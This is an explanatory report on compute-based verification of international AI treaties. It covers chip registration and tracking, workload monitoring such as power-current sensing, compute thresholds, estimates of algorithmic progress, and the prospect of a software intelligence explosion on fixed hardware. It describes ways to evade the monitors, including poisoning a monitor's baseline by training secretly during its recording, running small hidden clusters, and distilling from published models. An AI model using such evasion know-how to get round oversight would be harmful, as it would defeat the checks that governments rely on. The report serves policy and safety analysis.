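# Software-only AI progress as a threat to compute-based verification of AI agreements

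## What compute-based verification measures

Compute-based verification is a family of proposals for checking whether countries keep an agreement to limit artificial intelligence (AI). Inspectors would count the specialised chips that AI runs on, determine what those chips are doing, and add up how much computing power, or compute, went into building each AI system. The agreement would forbid any system that took more than a set amount. But compute is only an input, and the danger comes from what the resulting system can do. If developers learn to build a more capable system with the same compute, inspectors can count every chip correctly and still not detect the increase in capability.

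Developers build modern AI systems using compute, algorithms and data. They train a model, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, chips process the data while an algorithm adjusts the numbers to improve the model's output. Running the trained model to produce output is called inference. For example, a company might spend months training a chatbot, which then performs inference each time it answers a user.

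More compute, better data or better algorithms can each improve a model, but only compute is easy to count. An algorithm may fit on a page or in a researcher's memory, and anyone with access to a dataset can copy it in secret. Chips are physical objects with serial numbers. A handful of firms make them, and developers of the most capable models run thousands of them in data centres whose size and power draw are hard to hide. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, bases its approach on this difference, because states can put verifiable controls on a physical asset more easily than on data or algorithms.

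Still, compute is a stand-in for what a model can do. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set out a full draft treaty. They would rather restrict training by the finished model's capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. They write that "computational resources are an available proxy."

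### Units and terms

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. The total computation used to train a model is measured in FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second and is usually compared with that of the H100, an AI chip from the American firm Nvidia that performs up to 990 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. That speed is one H100-equivalent, so a chip twice as fast counts as two.

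A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which an agreement or law bans, licenses or monitors a training run. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have covered DeepSeek-V3, which used three times that much training compute.

Software progress means better algorithms, data and training methods that reach a given capability with less compute. Suppose a new method matches last year's best model with a third of the compute. The compute efficiency gain is then 3. Effective compute combines the two quantities:

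effective compute = training compute × compute efficiency gain since a reference date

If a new training method needs only a third of the compute that last year's method needed for the same result, a 10^24 FLOP run with the new method has an effective compute of 3 × 10^24 FLOP by last year's standard. An inspector would still count 10^24 FLOP, because compute verification is designed to measure training compute, and that count does not include the efficiency gain.

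### Finding the chips and following new ones

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt work towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). The United States and China would lead the coalition that runs it. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires monitoring of runs above 10^22. To enforce these limits, inspectors have to find existing chips, track new ones from the factory, confirm what the declared chips are doing, and compare each training total with the thresholds. If inspectors miss chips in the first two steps, the training totals will leave out any computation done on them, however accurate the totals are for declared chips.

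A covered cluster is any set of chips totalling more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 of hardware at 2025 prices, that sits in one place, shares fast connections or works together over a network. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building would qualify. Within 120 days, each country must move its covered clusters into declared facilities and hand over a register of the chips' location, type, number and interconnections, with serial numbers where it has them. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction. Owners keep their property, but a small firm might have to move its machines into a larger data centre and use them remotely.

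The figure of 16 comes from calculating how long a cluster would take to reach each threshold. With 8-bit arithmetic and chips running at half their peak speed, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic, 16 H100s need 7.3 days to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the ban at 10^24. An unregistered cluster of that size could therefore cross the first threshold undetected but would have to run for years to cross the second. Larger clusters are much faster but easier to find. The table lists the draft's own judgements about detection alongside running times calculated from the same assumptions.

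| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | How hard to find, according to Scher and colleagues | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Likely to be challenging | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 100 | Quite difficult below this size | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably easy | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | Easy | 2 minutes | 3 hours |

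Clusters of about 100 to 1,000 chips are difficult to police because they are small enough that inspectors might miss them and fast enough to exceed the ban's compute limit within weeks or months. For these, the draft relies on domestic authorities, who can require owners to report, check distributors' sales records, and interview the technicians who build data centres. This should work well against a private owner, but it works much less well when the government itself wants to hide the cluster. Scher and colleagues concede that gathering chips into declared sites may not give enough assurance if a country sabotages its own search. They also propose intelligence gathering and challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites at another party's request.

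Scher and Thiergart (2024), in an earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise inspectors to put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for secret data centres. They argue that as distributed training improves, a violator can split one training run across many modest-sized sites connected by a network, which makes chips more reliable to track than buildings.

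New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few firms can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them, and two or three companies dominate production of the specialised memory attached to them. The draft would have inspectors follow each chip from fabrication to its installation in a declared cluster. Any plant that inspectors cannot monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and countries outside the agreement could expect to be refused if they tried to buy them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China's growing domestic chip industry complicates monitoring, but they still judge it feasible. Harack and colleagues point out that consumer hardware is also a complication, because the most powerful gaming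 graphics cards come close to specialised AI chips in capability.

### What the declared chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know what the chips compute. Scher and Thiergart describe the basic method as compute accounting. A data centre logs every job, and inspectors check samples of the log, for instance by rerunning part of a job on machines that both sides trust and comparing the results. The operator then has to show that the chip-hours left unexplained are too few for a forbidden training run. A cruder method limits how much data groups of chips can exchange. Training across many chips requires exchanging large volumes of data, whereas a model answering questions in text sends very little, so inspectors could allow 128 chips to communicate freely with one another but give them only a low-bandwidth connection to the outside. The group could serve users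 but would be nearly useless as part of a larger training run.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, organise the available methods into six layers:

1. Security features inside AI chips could log what each chip does. They offer the fullest view, but states would have to trust the chips' suppliers and perhaps replace insecure chips.
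2. Network taps could copy the data that passes between chips, and analysts would compare it with the declared work. Operators could fit some versions to existing machines; the strongest need redesigned hardware around the chip.
3. Analog sensors could record physical quantities such as power use. Inspectors would test whether the declared jobs are genuine and whether they add up to the total that the sensors imply.
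4. Whistleblower programmes could encourage staff to report violations. They need little preparation, but their success depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are.
5. Interviews with personnel could expose inconsistencies, unless the people interviewed lie well.
6. National intelligence agencies could collect evidence without the other side's cooperation, though third parties would struggle to check it.

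Each of the six layers, when fully built, is meant to be able to verify compliance without the others, so if one fails, the others can compensate. All six are used to confirm that declared uses of compute are what the owner says and to rule out undeclared uses, in known or hidden data centres. The RAND design covers activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months, while MIRI's register starts at 16 chips. RAND's conclusions would not automatically apply to an agreement that had to police clusters of a few hundred chips.

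In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by a GPU, using a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses the current in a cable from outside. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to permitted work, which was idling and inference, so that anything unlike it would raise an alarm. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five different ways. When training alternated with declared inference, the monitor detected all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds, and it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

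The monitor depends on an initial recording of declared work, and an operator who secretly trains during that recording can make it miss hidden training later while everything appears normal. The number of false alarms also grows with the number of chips. At one per chip every 8.8 hours, a data centre with 100,000 chips would generate about 11,000 an hour, although this rate is based on a single alarm and could be far too high or too low. Scher and Thiergart had expected classification by power use to be difficult against a state that wants to cheat, but possible if inspectors got temporary access to the code and so to correctly labelled examples. Kimpson's results fit that expectation fairly well, since the method works when the examples are correctly labelled.

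An alarm of this kind shows that a chip is training. MIRI's draft permits training below 10^24 FLOP, so inspectors must also know how much training took place. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, calls checking a FLOP limit arguably more demanding than checking that a data centre does only inference. The advantage of a FLOP limit is that some training can continue.

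Secrecy is the other obstacle, since no government wants a rival's inspectors reading its models and data. Harack and colleagues propose that a data centre produce cryptographic commitments as it works. These are short strings that fix what the code and data were without revealing them. The operator would later send the real code and data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and inspected. Machines there would check that this material matches the commitments, run the agreed tests, and release only the verdict. The commitments could come from confidential-computing features that some leading chips already have, or from new equipment in the data centre's network.

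The Oxford Martin report concludes that states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years, with serious effort and no speculative technology. Harack and colleagues reach this conclusion under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that training will spread across many small sites at little cost and that algorithms may improve quickly. Their conclusion concerns whether a state can prove that its computations followed a rule, not whether the rule still keeps dangerous systems out of reach. Baker and colleagues say of their own scheme that even a perfect check that a model took fewer than a given number of operations would not show whether that number was the right limit.

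### The thresholds

MIRI's draft sets three thresholds for training compute. Above 10^22 FLOP, a developer must report a training run in advance, with its code, data and estimated total compute, and may begin only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve it in writing. Training above 10^24 FLOP is banned. For further training of existing models, the ban starts at 10^23 FLOP, because many of those models passed 10^24 before any agreement and their owners have published them for anyone to download. The draft counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so that developers cannot lower their totals by using less precise arithmetic.

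Scher and colleagues chose 10^22 partly because models of that size have so far looked harmless and because a hobbyist is unlikely to cross it by accident. They set the ban slightly below the leading models of mid-2025 to leave a margin for better algorithms, which reduce the compute needed for a given capability. The draft also restricts research into such algorithms and lets officials revise the thresholds. The head of its technical body could change a threshold immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the governing council approved it. The United States and China would each hold a veto.

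Two existing laws set higher thresholds, and neither forbids training above them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce the risks. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and requires developers of such models to meet transparency and incident-reporting duties. MIRI's draft would ban training above a tenth of the European threshold, or a hundredth of the Californian one. It would make training DeepSeek-V3 illegal, although that model falls under both legal thresholds. Both laws rely initially on figures from developers. Misreporting is illegal, but neither law gives a rival government a way to detect it.

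### What exists in December 2026

Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure that none leaves, without any new technology. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work could also start with little preparation. Scher and Thiergart argue that such access can often make up for missing technology, provided governments are willing to grant it. Current chips also have confidential-computing features, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that the chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state.

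Most of the rest is at the prototype stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two projects under way in 2026. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips that uses network taps and reruns recorded work to check it. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification tools and publishes the results, including failures. The second project may be more informative, because a tool that works only with an honest operator is of little use in a treaty. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft that MIRI hosts, combines several of these parts into one design. It would check random samples from records the operator had already committed to, tie each computation to a particular machine and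 time, and wipe memory to clear out hidden work. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a cryptographic system that lets a provider prove which model produced a given response, and suggests that such proofs could help check rules on the pace of AI development.

No one has built a neutral data centre of the kind the Oxford Martin proposal describes. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not have verified rules on data-centre computation at the time of their report, but could after five years of serious effort. They think states might build and deploy off-chip devices after as little as several months of concentrated work, whereas new features inside chips would take several years to spread through the world's stock. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of two to five years just to develop chip features that would resist secret cheating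 by a capable state. Until such features exist, their draft relies on inspectors with continuous access to the machines and on switching off chips that could not be used safely.

The tools have gained political support inside the industry. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government, in a statement titled *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development.

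The United States and China are not close to an agreement that such tools could verify, though they now talk about AI. After a summit in Washington in September, they announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). They planned to use the dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct line for warnings about serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). On 19 November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump,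 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that pledge would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

None of these reported commitments requires a country to cap training compute, register chips or admit foreign inspectors to its data centres. The United States still uses export restrictions to control China's supply of AI chips, and it tightened them just before the Shenzhen meeting.

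## How fast software progress has been, and what drives it

MIRI's draft treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, but developers can get more capability out of 10^24 FLOP each year. Well-known estimates of the compute needed to repeat the previous year's result range from about a third of the original amount to about a sixtieth. At the slowest of these rates, a capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP would come within the treaty's limit after about four years, and at the fastest, in less than 14 months.

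### Two ways to measure the rate

The direct method holds capability fixed. A researcher picks a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), finds the models that reach it, and tracks the smallest amount of training compute among them over time. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in 2020 by rebuilding published models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports their result: matching AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, or about 1.7 times less each year.

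Scher, the draft treaty's lead author, applied the method to language models from 2023 to 2025 in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher combined estimates of training compute with a composite benchmark score and fitted a separate line for each capability level. The training compute needed to reach a given level fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold a year in an average that gives more weight to the levels Scher trusts more.

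Each line rests on only a few models, and the results can be absurd. Anson Ho (2026), in Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI*, notes that one of these lines implies a gain of 30,000× a year. The implied gain is even larger if we compare OpenAI's GPT-5 with xAI's Grok 4, which came out about a month earlier and performed similarly but used roughly five times the training compute. Repeating that gain every month for a year would cut the training compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 240 million.

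The alternative is to fit one equation relating compute, date and capability to many models at once. For their 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and recorded how well each one predicted text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, two long-established test collections. A model's prediction error, called its loss, falls as the model gets more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and more training data:

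loss = A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, and the other letters are constants that the researchers fit. To capture software progress, Ho and colleagues multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the publication date, so a 2020 model counts as larger and trained on more data than a 2015 model with the same N and D. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so compute efficiency grows at the sum of the two factors' growth rates. The fit implies that the compute needed for a given loss halves about every eight months, or falls almost threefold a year. The preprint of their paper gave a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time. The conference version gives a 90 per cent interval of 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to efficiency gains of 1.5× to 64× a year.

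A later paper with the same lead author needed only two terms. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single capability scale and then fitted:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the capability that extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the software. k was estimated from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because each generation comes in several sizes trained with the same recipe. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The yearly compute efficiency gain is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×.

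*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that software progress multiplied effective compute by about 3.5 a year. The paper measures capability by time horizon, a metric from the AI evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It calculates how much effective compute must have grown to produce the observed rise in time horizons, then attributes to software the growth that actual training compute doesn't account for.

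| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (90% interval) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Many benchmarks, leading models | 6× | 1× to 50× (across Llama families) |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Length of software tasks | 3.5× | 2× to 37× (95% interval) |
| MIRI, 2025 | Cheapest model at each capability level, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60×; overall guess for the next year 20× | 2× to 200× (80% interval, for the guess) |
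| Anson Ho, 2026 | All training, judged from the literature | 10× | 2× to 50× (80% interval) |

### Why the estimates differ

Every range in the table includes both 3× and 30× a year. The estimates are compatible, but mainly because they are so imprecise.

Estimates of software progress rest on little data. The 2025 estimate by Ho and colleagues takes its value of k from just 12 models. Using only the Llama 2 models would give an estimate of 4× a year, and using only Llama 3.1 would give 20×. Whitfill and colleagues rely on just two model families to estimate the effect of compute on time horizon. Companies also often keep the training compute of their best models secret, so outsiders have to estimate it, and any error carries over into the measured rate of progress.

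The estimates also cover different parts of training. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training turns it into a useful assistant or teaches it to reason step by step. The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training and stops in 2023, before reasoning models appeared. Anson Ho lists one estimate that early reasoning models brought a gain of roughly 10× on science and mathematics benchmarks. Later studies include some of this gain, but they lack good figures for the compute used in post-training. This difference in coverage probably explains part of the rise from 3× in the older data to 10× or more in the newer data.

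Distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger "teacher" model, can raise the measured rate further. Anson Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. Researchers usually leave out the teacher's compute, so the result looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency even though it depended on the larger model. Developers also tune their models to popular benchmarks, which raises scores more than it raises usefulness. Ho expects this tuning to inflate the estimates only slightly.

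The statistical method can also be biased because companies decide how much compute and data to use after small experiments have shown them how good their algorithms are. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this can push the 2024 estimate in either direction. If companies with better algorithms use less data because they can compete without it, the equation attributes too little of the fall in loss to data and too much to the passage of time. The fitted value of β, the exponent on data, is about 0.04, whereas controlled experiments give about 0.37. Whitfill's first-pass reading is that the 2024 method overstates the growth rate about ninefold, in which case progress would be roughly 13 per cent a year rather than 3×.

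Such a low figure is hard to reconcile with direct comparisons. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about the same training compute as GPT-3 from 2020 and does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Anson Ho calculates that this implies progress of 2× to 5× a year. Whitfill also warns that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. The evidence supports a rate of several times a year, but not a more exact estimate.

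### Catch-up and the frontier

These figures mix two kinds of progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to do something that an existing model can do. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best model that anyone could train with a given amount of compute, including abilities that no model has yet shown. Catch-up is often faster, because latecomers know that the goal is reachable, may have read how the leader reached it, and can distil from the leader's model. It is also easier to measure, because measuring frontier progress properly would require training a very large model with old methods to see how far it fell short, and hardly anyone pays for that.

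If the dangerous capability already exists when governments sign an agreement, catch-up is the rate that matters to a compute threshold, because it determines how soon someone can reproduce that capability with a training run below the limit. Already published models could still serve as teachers for distillation.

MIRI's draft is mainly meant to prevent superintelligence, which nobody has built and so nobody can distil from. The rate of progress at the frontier therefore matters more than the catch-up rate, and the catch-up estimate of 16× to 60× probably overstates frontier progress. A ban on large training runs would also stop the supply of better models to distil from. Small models could keep approaching the best pre-agreement models, but distillation would do little to help them surpass those models.

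### Gains that grow with scale

OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If training methods had become 10× more efficient each year, DeepSeek-V3's would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, which Anson Ho finds hard to believe because the two models have such similar designs. One possible explanation is that a few innovations save more compute in larger training runs, so their benefit grew as developers scaled up.

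Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this with small models. They started from a Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and undid its improvements one at a time to see how much more compute it needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 2, and together they reduced it by a factor of less than 10. They also trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. The gap between the designs widened with scale. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

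They identified another scale-dependent change, in how developers divide compute between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any increase in compute into a larger model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. This recipe is known as Chinchilla, after the model they trained with it. The two recipes give similar results in small training runs but different results in large ones.

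Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, they calculate a total gain over the LSTM of about 3,360×. The move to Transformers contributes 352×, the Chinchilla recipe 3.7×, and all the improvements that work equally well at any scale 2.6×. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the gain. The total gain works out to 2.1× a year between 2012 and 2023. An earlier version of the paper extrapolated to about 10^23 FLOP and got 2.23× a year.

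At 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the same period may have been only about 20×. Moore's law, the regular improvement in computer chips, would have given 32× in ten years.

If this is right, much of what researchers have measured as software progress is a by-product of larger compute budgets. If developers adopted the Transformer, invented nothing else, and trained with more compute every year, their models would seem to gain efficiency each year when compared with an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. They would show no gain over the previous year's Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the same series of models can show efficiency growth of 63 per cent a year against one baseline and zero against another.

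The extrapolation is the weak point. The experiments ran from 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP, and the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17, so the original projection to 10^23 covers at least five orders of magnitude with no data. Over that range, a modest error in a slope produces a large error in the total. Gundlach and colleagues report that the two changes still explain most of the gain if the difference between the slopes is 25 per cent larger or smaller, but the sizes of the multipliers change. The LSTM curve is the less reliable of the two, because few people have tried to scale LSTMs and better settings might narrow the gap. The experiments also did not cover data or post-training.

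Other work supports the general pattern. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports tests on a 165-million-parameter model in which three improvements that help at any scale together saved 3.5× in compute. Josephson contrasts this with 10× to 50× for the Transformer in large runs, a figure taken from published work rather than the same tests. However, scale-dependence cannot explain all of the progress. Anson Ho points out that models improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute.

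### Better data

Developers may also have saved compute by choosing better training text. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) compares Llama 2 with Qwen3, a later model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Millidge argues that their designs and training set-ups are practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs vastly better. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 trained on large amounts of synthetic data (text generated by other models) aimed at mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Millidge bases this view on experience, without detailed evidence, and suggests testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

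In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7.

Those two factors multiply to 44, but Patel and Han found only about a 15-fold gain, or 1.57× a year, when they compared the 2019 recipe and dataset directly with the 2025 pair. Gundlach and colleagues saw a similar shortfall when they combined improvements they had first tested separately. Adding up the savings from individual innovations is therefore likely to exaggerate progress.

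This is better evidence than Millidge's comparison, because Patel and Han changed one thing at a time. But their models were very small, and they suspect that careful text selection matters most for small models, because these have little room to waste on bad text, while a large model can absorb almost anything. They used 10^19 FLOP, a thousandth of the monitoring threshold in MIRI's draft. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of larger runs, between 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP, in which most older web datasets came within a factor of three of one another, although the study claimed a tenfold gain for its own new dataset.

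The two explanations can both be true. Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predict a fixed body of text, which gives little evidence about the value of choosing different text. Patel and Han worked at a scale too small to show the Transformer's full advantage, and their oldest recipe, GPT-2, was already a Transformer. Progress before 2023 probably came more from design changes whose benefits depend on scale, and recent progress more from better data.

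### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 five months later. According to Josephson, the final training run for Meta's model took about 30.84 million hours of H100 time. DeepSeek needed 2.788 million hours, about one-eleventh as many, on the H800, a slightly worse version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export rules. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that its model, before post-training, beat Meta's on most benchmarks, with a clear lead in code and mathematics.

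Much of the saving came from DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the model for each piece of text. Llama 3.1 405B uses 11 times as many parameters at each step. DeepSeek also did some of its arithmetic at lower precision, which lets each chip do more operations per hour. It reports that better data accounted for part of the improvement over its previous model.

Meta puts the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European Union's threshold of 10^25. DeepSeek-V3 is more capable but falls below the threshold. Inspectors who counted chip-hours would have rated Meta's model as by far the bigger concern.

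This pair of models is a poor guide to the yearly rate, though. An elevenfold saving in five months equals more than 300× a year, far above any estimate in the table. The hours counted also exclude DeepSeek's earlier experiments, and some people doubt DeepSeek's figures altogether, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), the paper behind Josephson's article. Josephson adds that DeepSeek's most valuable techniques work best at large scale. DeepSeek had fewer and weaker chips than Meta, but it still had thousands of them.

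### What a small hidden cluster gains

A secret project would have far less compute than the companies whose models set these trends, so it would benefit less from innovations whose gains grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at about 20× at 10^16 FLOP and 3,360× at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, so each tenfold cut in compute reduces the gain by a factor of about 2.3 on average. At that rate, a project with a hundredth of the leaders' compute would get roughly a fifth of their gain.

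This helps inspectors, but to a limited extent. A hidden cluster would be small only compared with those of the leading companies. Even 100 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP within months, enough to use the Transformer at a scale where most of that architecture's advantage appears.

The cluster could not keep growing. The training compute of notable models rose about 4.1× a year, and each increase added to the benefit of scale-dependent methods. With a fixed number of chips, the project loses that part of the headline rate of software progress and has to rely on improvements that work at constant scale. The closest measurement of those improvements is the 1.57× a year that Patel and Han found. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes about five years, compared with one year at Anson Ho's 10×.

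A hidden project would probably fall between the two figures, even if automated research did not speed up the work. The lower figure leaves out post-training, synthetic data and distillation from published models, all of which a small cluster can use.

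## Whether automated research can make large gains on fixed hardware

Software progress so far has come mostly from human researchers whose employers kept buying more chips. An agreement that capped compute would end the growth in chips, but AI systems could take over the research. Each software improvement would then let a developer run more or better AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers would look for further improvements. If this loop made AI progress accelerate on fixed hardware, it would be a software intelligence explosion.

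The loop accelerates progress only if the AI workforce grows faster than the research gets harder. Researchers make the easy improvements first, and the remaining ones take more work.

### The condition for acceleration

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) explains the condition with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress keeps slowing down.

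Now suppose that each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. Two researchers write the next three papers in a month and a half, and every later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before it. Under these assumptions, efficiency would become infinite after eight months, but physical limits would stop the growth before then.

The returns to research, r, summarise this in one number: how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If S is software efficiency and K is all the research effort so far, then, in suitable units:

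S = K^r

To double S, researchers must multiply K by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the previous one. But on fixed chips, doubling S also doubles the number of AI researchers, so they get through the work twice as fast:

time for the next doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × time for the last doubling

When r is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last (11 per cent less at r = 1.2), and when r is below 1, each takes more (35 per cent more at r = 0.7).

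Even a slowing feedback loop can produce large gains at first. Forethought calculates that if r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Those five doublings would improve software about 30-fold in a little under a year.

That figure measures software improvement rather than compute efficiency. Forethought counts software as doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of an AI researcher. A better training method can also produce a more capable researcher, so Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) treats one doubling of training efficiency as equivalent to about two doublings of software. The 30-fold improvement therefore converts to a compute efficiency gain of about 5.5-fold. This is within the range of recent yearly estimates, so AI researchers would have matched the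 historical pace without any new chips.

### Forethought's simulation

Forethought simulates what happens after a company fully automates its AI research. The simulation assumes that the company's compute stays constant and that it can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The outcome depends mainly on three quantities.

| Quantity | Range | Median | Main evidence |
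|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times | Surveys of AI researchers, estimates of particular savings, a simple economic model |
| r at full automation | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | Past efficiency gains compared with growth in the number of researchers, then adjusted |
| Distance to the limits of software | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude | 11 | Comparison with human learning, plus guesses about how far AI could surpass it |

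To estimate the initial speed-up, Forethought used a survey of just five AI researchers. They guessed that such a workforce would make overall AI progress 2 to 20 times faster, with an average of 5. If software accounts for half of all progress, software progress would have to become 10 times faster to produce that average. When the researchers estimated separate savings, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers implied a 28-fold speed-up. Forethought chose a lower median, partly because weaker AI systems will probably have made the easiest improvements before full automation arrives.

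Forethought's estimate of r starts from Epoch AI's finding that training efficiency in image recognition doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research input. Forethought raised this figure to 2.8 because more efficient training also allows more capable models, and then to 4 to include post-training. It then lowered the figure to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get the easy gains that come with each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns will probably worsen before full automation. Dividing and multiplying 1.2 by three gives the range of 0.4 to 3.6.

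Each of these steps is a judgement, and the result is sensitive to them. Without the doubling for capability, the result would be about 0.6, and progress would slow down.

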